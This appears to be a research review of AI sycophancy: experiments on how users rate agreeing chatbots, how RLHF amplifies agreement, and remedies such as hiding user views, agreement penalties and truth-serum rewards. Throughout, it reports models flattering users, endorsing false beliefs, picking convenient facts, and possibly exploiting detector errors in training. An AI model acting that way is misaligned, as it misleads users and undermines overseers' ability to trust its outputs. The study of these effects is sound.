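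| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Users approve more of responses that defend them. In relative terms, they rated quality 9 to 15 percent higher and trust 6 to 9 percent higher, and their stated likelihood of returning was about 13 percent higher.

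The live chat also shows how people respond to advice when they don't know the adviser's policy. One chatbot defended everybody and the other condemned everybody, regardless of what had happened. A user who knew the instructions would have learned nothing from the verdict about whether she was in the right, although she might have learned something from the arguments. But the two groups ended up a full point apart, as we would expect if people took the chatbot to be impartial. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", and in the second study, those who thought the adviser more objective were more strongly influenced by it.

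That second study also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had written the same text. People who thought it came from an AI rated it lower and trusted it less, but it changed their judgement of the quarrel just as much. People's approval of an adviser is therefore an unreliable measure of how far the adviser has changed their minds, whereas in the café model approval is a direct function of belief.

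The main limitation of these experiments is the lack of a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read neutral replies as taking their side. The results show that people prefer being defended to being condemned, but not whether an assistant that already tends to agree would gain by agreeing more.

### Beyond the default level of agreement

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was an ordinary assistant with no special instructions. The others were told to put accuracy before agreement ("objective"), to be gently supportive, or to agree with the user even when that meant being inaccurate. Naveed and Fain first measured how often each version gave a correct answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people each talked with one version about three policies: stronger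 moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | | |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the versions on five-point scales, and they also trusted the objective version about half a point less than the ordinary one. The ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones did not differ significantly on any of these measures, although their accuracy under pressure ranged from 60 percent down to 9 percent. All four versions did about equally well on general-knowledge questions asked without pressure, so the instructions had changed how readily the model gave in to pressure while leaving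 its general knowledge about the same.

Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy-approval gap, a name that could mislead because the accuracy scores come from factual questions and the ratings from discussions of policies on which people reasonably disagree. The raters never saw the wrong answers, so the study doesn't show that anyone prefers them. It also can't separate the effect of agreement from that of manner, because the instructions changed both. Sounding cold may have lowered the objective version's ratings.

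In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the assistant's feedback. The final emails showed no detectable difference in quality between the objective and ordinary versions of the assistant. Users of the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the ordinary one, so its criticism may have prompted more work without a visible benefit on an easy task.

An experiment under way at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology should help to separate the effects of what an answer says from the effects of how it is worded. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, the researchers independently vary how far an answer shifts toward the user's belief and how flattering its wording is, then measure the quality of people's decisions.

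In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants talked briefly with three unlabelled assistants: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent picked the affirming assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

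In a separate study of 391 people, the same team found that an affirming assistant scored higher than an impartial one for emotional support, recognising people's strengths and giving them certainty, but no higher for practical information. In a third study, over three weeks of conversations, people again found the affirming assistant more helpful and felt better understood by it, but they were not significantly more certain of their own views than people with the impartial one. An assistant can evidently win approval by making people feel understood, even if it doesn't make them more confident that they are right.

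### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

A user who cares only about accuracy may still prefer an assistant that agrees with her. Like the readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of newspapers, she can take agreement as a sign that the source is well informed, and so rate an agreeing answer higher.

To separate the two motives, an experimenter can collect ratings after people learn the truth, when agreement is no longer evidence of accuracy. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) describes a registered experiment that does this. Each of 800 people answers multiple-choice questions and, on 30 of them, sees an answer presented as an AI's. She estimates how likely it is to be correct, with a reward for accuracy, and rates it from zero to five stars. Her ratings help determine the kind of AI answers she will get.

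Three things vary between participants:

- The questions cover either English usage and mathematics or common misperceptions about social and political groups.
- Participants learn the correct answer either before or after they rate the AI's.
- When a participant is wrong, the AI agrees with her either 45 or 25 percent of the time. When she is right, it always agrees 75 percent of the time.

Whether the AI is correct and whether it agrees with the participant are both random, so every participant should see all four combinations. The key comparison, once the participant has learned the truth, is between a wrong answer that matches her own and a wrong answer that doesn't. Both are equally useless to her as information, so a higher rating for the matching answer would reflect a taste for agreement, or perhaps sympathy for a mistake she also made.

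Comparing the two rates of agreement can also show whether people discount an adviser that agrees too easily. If a participant is right 60 percent of the time, agreement from the less agreeable AI should raise her confidence in her answer to 82 percent, while agreement from the more agreeable one should raise it to only 71 percent. The AI's overall accuracy barely changes, because when she is wrong it gives the correct answer 47 percent of the time in one case and 44 percent in the other. Informed users, who might learn the pattern over 30 questions, should therefore trust the more agreeable AI's agreement less, while naive users would trust both equally.

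Caprini and colleagues planned to collect the data in May 2026 but do not appear to have published results as of December. In their registration, they mention a pilot in which the smallest effect was 0.62 standard deviations, but they do not give its direction.

Some evidence suggests that approval depends on when people give it. *RLHS* (2025) compared a small Llama model trained on immediate ratings with one trained on ratings that took some later consequences into account. Users of the first model reported slightly higher satisfaction at the time, but their satisfaction fell once they learned the outcome. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of agreeing with users, since an answer can please them at first for many reasons.

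### From raters' choices to a reward

Developers train models on raters' choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a modest preference for agreement in such choices, which varied across three public comparison datasets. When the user had made a claim, an automatic grader scored how far each reply validated it and judged whether the claim deserved validation.

| Data set | Who chose | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Difference for mistaken moral claims |
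|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

In the remaining comparisons, the largest group in each set, the two replies were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was right. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in the first two sets and 4 in the third. But visitors to Chatbot Arena also favoured, by 23 points, agreement with mistaken claims about morality and relationships, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. So no single approval payoff holds for all raters.

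In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues explain how such choices become a training reward. In the standard method, the difference between the preference model's scores for two replies is the log odds that a rater prefers the first. If raters choose an endorsement of a false belief over a correction 60 percent of the time, the endorsement scores ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, higher. If a model initially endorses the belief 30 percent of the time, the training formula given earlier raises that to 39 percent when β is 1 and to 76 percent when β is 5. Strong enough optimization can therefore turn raters' mild preference into a strong tendency in the model. The effect depends on the average of these log odds, so a few corrections that raters overwhelmingly prefer can outweigh many that narrowly lose. The team also had public preference models score 64 endorsing and 64 correcting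 replies to each of many questions that contained a user's mistake. Endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On those questions, sycophancy rose as the highest-scoring reply was picked from more candidates, and on the rest it fell.

The same team conjectures that the bias is greatest when people rate replies to their own questions, because they may share the mistake in the question. The 23-point difference in Chatbot Arena, where people do this, is consistent with the conjecture. However, the three data sets also differ in their subjects, instructions and the models that wrote the replies.

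### Thirty decisions after a chat

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann measured what people did after talking to a sycophantic assistant. They recruited about 1,500 American adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions from a set of thirty. The decisions included how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and a fund, and how much tax someone owed. Most carried real payments. Conlon and Schwardmann took the tasks from an earlier study, so they could not have picked decisions that favoured a particular result.

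Each decision had the same steps:

1. The participant read about the task and said which of two directions she was leaning in, for example toward sending a lot or sending little.
2. The computer assigned her to no chat, to a chatbot that imitated an ordinary assistant, or to a more sycophantic one. The last had an extra instruction to help her feel confident in her leaning and her reasons.
3. If she had a chatbot, she talked to it for two and a half to four minutes, starting from a suggested message that stated her leaning.
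4. She made her final choice.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured sycophancy by which considerations the chatbot raised. Their list of 201 considerations included good pay for the time a task takes, which is a reason to do more of it, and boredom, which is a reason to do less. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it.

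To see how this affected choices, they compared people who initially leaned in opposite directions. If the chatbots had pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, the two groups' average choices would have moved apart.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of raising a consideration that supports the leaning | | 29 points | 59 points |
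| Share of considerations that support the leaning | | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot brought the groups closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the original gap. Each group moved about a tenth of a standard deviation. The estimated effect was to bring the groups closer on 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, which asked what people would pay for coffee, gave any evidence of the groups moving apart, and that evidence was borderline.

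Sycophancy still affected people. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was almost the same as without any chat, and the difference between the two chatbots is very unlikely to be due to chance. Across tasks, the share of supporting considerations in the chatbot's selection predicted people's choices better than how much it agreed with or flattered them.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science. Only six correctly predicted both that the chatbot would bring people's choices closer together and that its sycophancy would work against this. Although 85 percent correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, 82 percent expected it to drive choices apart. Only 10 percent predicted a narrowing as large as the one that occurred. (That comparison uses an estimate of 0.13 standard deviations, because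 the survey asked about certainty instead of choices in the three yes-or-no tasks.) Most of those who expected a narrowing thought that more sycophancy would increase it.

### Why a biased chatbot moved people away from their leanings

Conlon and Schwardmann's main explanation is that the chatbot, though selective, still told people things they had not thought of. As a made-up example, suppose there are four reasons for a choice and four against, all equally strong. Someone who leans toward the choice has already thought of three reasons for it and one against. A chatbot then gives her three reasons for and two against, without knowing which ones she has considered. On average, 0.75 of the supporting reasons and 1.5 of the opposing ones will be new to her, so she learns more reasons against the choice than for it even though the chatbot favoured her side.

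If the chatbot gives all four supporting reasons and only one opposing reason, she learns on average one new supporting reason and 0.75 of an opposing one, so the two effects nearly cancel. The proportions in this example, 60 and 80 percent, and the pattern of results are close to those of the two chatbots in the experiment.

Bayes plausibility implies that advice would have caused no average change in the participants' choices if their initial beliefs had been accurate on average, they had interpreted the advice correctly, and their choices had risen in proportion to their beliefs. Some would have moved toward their leaning and others away from it. The average shift suggests that many had started out too sure of their leaning, as people would if they had thought mostly about one side.

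Other results support the idea that people learned something. In tasks with a correct answer, errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat with the ordinary chatbot than without one. People also became more certain of their choices, and the gap did not narrow more in tasks where they deliberated longer. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by less than the ordinary one, though the difference was not always significant, and it raised certainty by more.

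However, the experiment doesn't show that people discounted the chatbot's bias. Conlon and Schwardmann mention discounting as a possibility, and also that a little validation may make people more willing to listen. In the example above, the user takes every reason at face value and still moves away from her leaning. Choices that move together also aren't necessarily better in tasks that depend on taste, such as deciding how generous to be.

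### Benefit and harm in different comparisons

Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic assistant made people surer that they were right, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that one moved people away from their leanings. Both can be true, because the studies measured sycophancy against different alternatives:

| Study | Sycophantic assistant | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Defends the user | One that condemns her | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
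| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirms the user | An impartial one | No more blame for the other person |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot | No chat | Choices move together |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | Choices stay further apart |
| Batista and Griffiths | Default chatbot | Random evidence | Fewer people find the rule |

An assistant can help people compared with no advice and still harm them compared with an impartial adviser. Batista and Griffiths made only the comparison with impartial advice in their rule-discovery experiment, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main result is about the comparison with no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test an impartial chatbot, but the less sycophantic of their two chatbots did more to bring people's choices together, so an impartial one might have done more still.

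The gap that Cheng and colleagues found may have arisen because the defending chatbot made people feel more in the right or because the condemning one made them feel less so. Ibrahim and colleagues tested 1,099 people in situations of conflict and found that a single conversation with an affirming assistant did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with an impartial assistant. This suggests condemnation accounts for part of the gap. But the two teams asked different questions, and if people read impartial replies as support, a comparison with an impartial assistant understates the effect of affirmation.

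The tasks also differed in how much useful information an assistant could offer. An assistant can explain tax brackets or point out that a repetitive job gets tiring. When someone describes a quarrel, it has only that person's account, so it can offer less useful information to outweigh its sycophancy. People may also defend their own conduct more strongly than a guess about a company's earnings. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but deciding how much to give a stranger is very different from asking whether one has treated a friend badly. They acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is at stake.

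Some harms would not appear in a single decision. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study of 1,364 people, those who used the affirming assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives by the end than those who used the impartial one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with other people. A brief chat about an experimenter's task also cannot produce the feedback loop in the simulated spirals, where the user returns to the same belief many times.

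### The approval payoff that fits the evidence

In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants rated the chatbot after each conversation and said whether they would like to have the same one again, knowing that their answer might count. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference that could be chance. The choice of model mattered more, as participants rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and were about 5 percentage points more likely to want it again.

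Participants also asked for help mainly where they later found it useful. They wanted a chat more often for complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often for moral tasks. The more sycophantic chatbot had a small disadvantage in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, where the alternative also took the user's side. Most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose the affirming assistant, but the alternatives there did not take their side, so the two results may not conflict.

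These results fit a payoff with two parts. One rises with how useful the reply seems. The other rises as the assistant moves from condemning the user to siding with her, then levels off at about the point where ordinary assistants already are. If so, developers have little to gain from making assistants more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models and found that all of them favoured the user's leaning, and that this tendency showed no significant upward trend since 2024.

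A developer who made an assistant more candid might still lose approval. The best evidence for this is the lower ratings of Naveed and Fain's objective version, though its manner may have caused them. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot that was less sycophantic than usual, so their study doesn't show whether people would have minded one.

None of these studies measured how approval changes with a user's belief that her plan is sound, so the threshold in the café model remains an assumption. The model's predictions could also change if people enjoy encouragement for its own sake, depending on the shape of the payoff. Suppose the assistant gets 1 if the user approves, plus a bonus b for each encouraging reply, whether or not she believes it. With a prior of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.8, the persuasion policy encourages 75 percent of users and earns 0.75 × (1 + b). Encouraging everyone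 earns only b, because nobody is then convinced. The persuasion policy remains better unless b is greater than 3, so a moderate taste for encouragement would not change the assistant's behaviour.

If approval rises in proportion to belief, however, the assistant does best to encourage everyone, even if users like encouragement only slightly. Informed users' beliefs average 0.6 under every policy, so the assistant can increase its payoff only by receiving the bonus for encouragement more often. Flattery could then earn higher ratings even from users who know it is uninformative.

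## Remedies: hiding the user's view and changing what is rewarded

An assistant can tailor its reply to a user's view only if it knows or can guess that view, so hiding the view is a possible remedy. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, five times as many players found the rule when the sequences did not depend on their guesses as when they used the default chatbot.

The three views of sycophancy differ on how much hiding the user's view should help. In the biased-selection view, hiding it breaks the feedback loop. If the fully sycophantic factual bot cannot see what the user thinks, it backs a random side in each round. With two facts to choose from, it reports a fact in favour of the truth with probability 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.6, the same as an impartial bot. With ten facts, it can nearly always support whichever side it picked, and the probability falls to 0.503. Its replies then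 carry almost no information about the truth. A naive user could still become sure of a falsehood by bad luck, but the bot would no longer reinforce her error.

In the cheap-talk view, a judge who hides her estimate can catch a speaker who knows nothing. Hiding it works less well against an expert who wants to look well informed, because he can often guess what most people expect. In the persuasion view, hiding the user's view may have no effect. If all users have the café owner's prior of 0.6 and threshold of 0.8, an assistant that never learns which side a particular user favours still does best by encouraging 37.5 percent of unsound plans.

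### Asking instead of telling

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how much the wording of a message matters. They started with 40 yes-or-no questions that have no settled answer, about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. One was whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds.

A language model rewrote each question as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that …") and a conviction ("I am convinced that …"). It also put the belief and conviction in the third person ("The user believes that …") and wrote a version of every message that denied the claim, making ten new messages per question. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered the resulting 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded every reply from 0 to 3 on five traits, including flattery and excessive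 agreement, for a maximum total of 15.

Replies to questions scored close to zero. Replies to other messages scored 24 percentage points higher, and in the team's statistical model, their odds of exceeding any given score were about 34 times as high. Compared with a plain statement, saying "I believe" or "the user believes" multiplied those odds by about 2.4, and expressing a conviction multiplied them by 2.6. First-person wording raised the odds by about a quarter over third-person wording. Most scores were still low, with a median of 1.

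Dubois and colleagues conclude that sycophancy rises with the certainty a user expresses. This would fit the persuasion view, in which confident users hear more false encouragement. But "I believe" drew more sycophancy than a plain statement, which sounds at least as certain, and users who said they were convinced drew little more than those who said they believed. Explicitly mentioning a belief may therefore matter more than how strongly the user expresses it.

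Part of the gap between questions and statements may also come from how the replies were graded, because a reply can hardly agree too much with an opinion that nobody has stated. Comparing how often the replies supported the claim when the user asked about it, asserted it and denied it would show whether the advice itself changed.

The team then tried rewriting statements as questions before answering them. In the control condition, the model simply repeated the statement and replied.

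| Instruction | Does the answering model see the user's statement? | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, relative to the control |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the statement, then answer (control) | Yes | 1 |
| Repeat it, then answer "without being sycophantic" | Yes | 0.54 |
| Rewrite it as a question, then answer | Yes | 0.38 |
| Answer a question that a separate model has written from it | No | 0.19 |

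Only the remedy in the last row actually hides the user's view, and it had the largest effect. But the remedy in the third row also worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic, even though the model had just read the statement. The theory of a sender who lacks information cannot explain that improvement, which fits better with the idea that much of sycophancy is a reflex triggered by the wording. *SWAY* (2026) also found that a direct instruction was unreliable, and that in some models it left sycophancy unchanged or increased it. Having the models consider both the user's assumption and its opposite before answering brought sycophancy close to zero in most of them.

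The tests used single messages written by a language model, on questions without correct answers. They don't show whether rewriting the questions made the advice more accurate, or whether the effect lasts in a long conversation.

When a user's view is hidden from the assistant, she can still combine it with the answer herself, so any evidence in it isn't lost. Suppose she is right 75 percent of the time and the assistant's own evidence is right 60 percent of the time. If the assistant answers without knowing her view and agrees with her, she should become 82 percent sure. If it sees her view, its best guess is always to agree with her, so its agreement gives her no new evidence and she should stay at 75 percent. If she mistook that agreement for an independent opinion as reliable as her own, she would become 90 percent sure, because she would be counting her own view twice.

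### Memory and personal advice

Rewriting one message to hide the user's view doesn't help much if the assistant remembers what the user said last week. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. On average, each student's conversations contained 90 queries and, including replies, about 34,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

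The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human raters on 81.5 percent of the replies they checked. Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation as context, and with a short "memory profile" that a language model had extracted from that conversation.

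| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the user's conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Two results count against the idea that the models learned what each student wanted to hear. Conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the student also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the two models for which the team measured it, a more accurate picture of the student's personality was not associated with more agreement. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and that instruction may have mattered more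 than the profiles' contents.

The results for political views were closer to the theory. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a possible US government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's conversation in context. The students rated from 1 to 4 how well each explanation matched their own politics. Including the conversation made no significant difference by itself. But when students said the model had inferred their politics very accurately, the match was 0.4 points closer for Claude and about 0.24 points closer for GPT-4.1 Mini than when the model had inferred nothing.

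We would expect this from a sender that can tailor its message only to a view it can infer. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same students rated both the inference and the explanation. Students who rate everything generously could produce some of the association, and the regression did not adjust for them.

Removing all context would make the assistant's opinion of the café less useful, because a good opinion depends on the rent, the owner's savings and how long she could live without a salary. The sender-receiver model can help decide which details to keep. The rent changes the probability that the plan is sound, whereas a note that she takes criticism badly changes only the probability that she will approve of the reply. The assistant could judge the plan without that note, then use it to word the reply tactfully. Some details affect both probabilities, as when she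 mentions only the costs that make her plan look good. The remedy therefore depends on separating facts about her situation from clues to what she wants to hear, and neither study tested a filter that does this.

Jain and colleagues suggest letting users control how much the assistant personalises its replies, and showing them which remembered details it used. An assistant could also compare its reply with one written without any context, to detect when it has started to mirror the user.

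### A penalty for agreement

The other approach lets the assistant know everything but changes what it gains from agreeing. In the café model, a large enough penalty for each approved unsound plan makes honesty the best policy. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest such change for RLHF, the training on human preferences described earlier. They subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief:

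penalty = (1/β) × ln(average of e^(β × reward) for endorsing replies ÷ the same average for correcting ones)

If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the earlier example, endorsements scored one point more than corrections, and training with β = 1 raised them from 30 to 54 percent of replies. The formula gives a penalty of one point, which keeps endorsements at 30 percent. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the policy trained with this penalty is closest to the one ordinary training would have produced.

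The correction requires a program that reliably detects agreement during training, and knowledge of which users are mistaken. Shapira and colleagues point out that agreement is often implicit, for example when a reply selects convenient facts, and that a model may learn to exploit the detector's errors during training. They did not test their exact penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

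### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't penalise agreement with wrong ones. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use a reward that needs neither correct answers nor human ratings. It comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. Their method works as follows:

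1. The model receives a true-or-false question together with a user's opinion, and produces 64 separate responses.
2. Each response gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". The 64 responses stand in for those people.
3. A program calculates the actual share of each answer, and the geometric mean of the predictions for it.
4. Each response gets an information score, ln(actual share of its answer ÷ mean predicted share). This is positive if the answer is more common than the group predicted.
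5. It also gets a prediction score, which is zero if its prediction matches the actual shares and negative otherwise.
6. Training makes responses with a high total more likely and those with a low total less likely.

Suppose 48 of 64 responses say "true", and all 64 predict that 60 percent will say "true". The information score is ln(0.75 ÷ 0.6) = 0.22 for "true" and ln(0.25 ÷ 0.4) = −0.47 for "false". The prediction score is −0.05 for every response. Each "true" response therefore totals 0.17 and each "false" response −0.52, and the 64 totals sum to zero.

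The reward depends on the difference between an answer's actual and predicted shares, so joining the majority is not enough to earn it. A response's own conclusion is evidence about what the other responses will conclude, so responses that reach "false" should predict more "false" answers than those that reach "true". The group's mean prediction averages over both kinds of response, so it is lower than the share of "false" answers that a response reaching "false" should predict.

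For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of question. The model's reasoning leads to "true" 80 percent of the time on one kind and to "false" 80 percent of the time on the other. A response that reaches "false" is four times as likely to be facing the second kind, so it should predict 68 percent "false". One that reaches "true" should predict 32 percent. If the other responses are honest and the group is large, the information scores are:

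| A response that reached "false" | If 80% reach "false" | If 80% reach "true" | Average, weighted 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "false" | +0.31 | −0.62 | +0.13 |
| Answers "true" to please the user | −0.62 | +0.31 | −0.43 |

The prediction score is the same in both rows, so honesty scores higher overall. Mytsyk and colleagues prove this for large groups in general. It also holds when some of the group is sycophantic, as long as the predictions are adjusted for this. Until they are, a block of sycophantic answers can be more common than predicted and earn a reward. The team therefore expected sycophancy to rise temporarily, and it did in four of five training runs.

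They also prove that switching every response to some other rule for answering can't raise the information scores. But the scores don't penalize two dishonest outcomes. If every response reports the opposite of its conclusion, the scores are as high as if every response were honest. If every response sides with the user and predicts that all of them will, every score is zero and training stops changing the model.

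### When following the user pays

Honesty earns more on average over many questions, but not on every question. Mytsyk and colleagues give a counterexample in which a response's conclusion is little help in predicting the others, so every response predicts that about 50 percent will agree with the user. If 90 percent of honest responses to one question would agree with her, always siding with her earns ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.59. Honest reporting earns 0.59 nine times out of ten and ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = −1.61 otherwise, which averages 0.37.

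On a question where only 10 percent would honestly agree with her, siding with her earns −1.61 and honesty still earns 0.37. If the two kinds of question are equally common, sycophancy averages −0.51. With predictions fixed at 50 percent, sycophancy would earn more on average than honesty only if more than nine in ten questions were of the first kind.

Mytsyk and colleagues call the exception the least damaging one, because the model already agrees with the user there. That is true if the aim is for the model to report its own conclusions, but it is less reassuring if the model and the user share a misconception. The reward can't detect a shared error, and they acknowledge that training would preserve it.

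The proof also assumes that sycophancy affects only the final answer, so that each response reaches an honest conclusion but with some probability reports the user's view instead. The team found responses like this, in which the reasoning led to one answer and the last line gave the user's. But in the attention-head experiments on Llama described earlier, the user's opinion began to influence the model before it had retrieved its own answer. If the opinion shifts the reasoning in all 64 responses, their "honest" conclusions are already sycophantic, and the reward will preserve them.

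### What the training achieved

The main test used SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, with 800 questions for training and 100 for testing. The flip rate, the share of answers that changed when the user's opinion was added, fell from 23 to 4 percent. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80 to 93 percent. Accuracy without the opinion fell by 2 points, which could be chance.

Three of the four methods that train on correct answers did about as well or slightly better, and one did clearly worse:

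| Training | Needs correct answers? | Flip rate afterwards | Change in accuracy with the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | No | 4% | +13 points |
| Reasoning steps found by a search (a method called SMART) | Yes | 17% | No change |
| Reward for correct answers | Yes | 5% | +17 points |
| Adjusting only the attention heads most responsible | Yes | 3% | +19 points |
| Examples in which the user's opinion doesn't affect the answer | Yes | 1% | +22 points |

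The last two methods also needed only about an eightieth of the computing power. The Bayesian Truth Serum is therefore most useful where nobody knows the right answers, as with much personal advice, but Mytsyk and colleagues tested it only on questions with fixed answers, and they ran each version once. On the true-or-false questions, flips fell significantly in only two of five small models. In conversations where the user kept pushing back, all five took longer to flip on average, three of them significantly.

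Results with other versions of the reward cast doubt on the explanation. When rewarded on the information score alone, the model ended up giving nearly the same answer to everything. Its flip rate fell under one of the two prompts, but its accuracy also fell by 25 points. The prediction score doesn't depend on the answer, yet using it alone reduced flips by 14 to 21 points, which Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain.

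They also tried three related rewards. Two versions of a "robust" truth serum, with stronger guarantees of honesty in small groups, did not significantly reduce sycophancy. A simpler reward, which gives a response points for matching another one and more points if their shared answer has been rare, worked about as well as the original. The team conjectures that most of the effect comes from the extra reward for rare answers. The judge in Hörner and Onuchic's model similarly keeps speakers honest by favouring the less expected of two plausible answers.

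### Factual answers, warnings and competition

Requiring an assistant to state only facts helps most if users know how it chose those facts. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, the source of the simulated spirals, that the requirement made false certainty rarer among naive users, but that even users who knew how the assistant chose its facts remained somewhat vulnerable.

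Warnings are meant to tell users what they don't know about the assistant. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people, who each discussed a real quarrel with a version of GPT-4o that always defended the user. One group saw no label. Another saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect. The third group's banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the fourth group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

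The third banner reduced people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and their wish to use it again by 0.15. Their belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08, which could be chance, and they were not significantly more willing to make amends. The data don't rule out a small benefit, because the 95 percent interval for the change in belief extends to a reduction of 0.19, beyond the 0.15 that the team had set in advance as the smallest effect worth finding.

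A warning works only if users can tell from it how much to discount the advice. This chatbot defended everyone, so its verdict deserved no weight, but users couldn't tell that from the words "may agree." More specific information might work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people whose interface exposed an AI agent's manipulative tactics rated its advice 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations lower than others did, even after both groups had learned the agent's true incentive. These lower ratings may not mean less influence, since the warning-label experiment shows that people can think less of an adviser without being less influenced by it.

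Having a person choose between two answers, as in Hörner and Onuchic's model, works only if one assistant is better informed, the chooser knows something she keeps to herself, and she wants the better-informed answer. The last condition is doubtful, because in the earlier study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who chose the affirming assistant were no more likely than the others to say that the assistant they chose had given the most useful advice.
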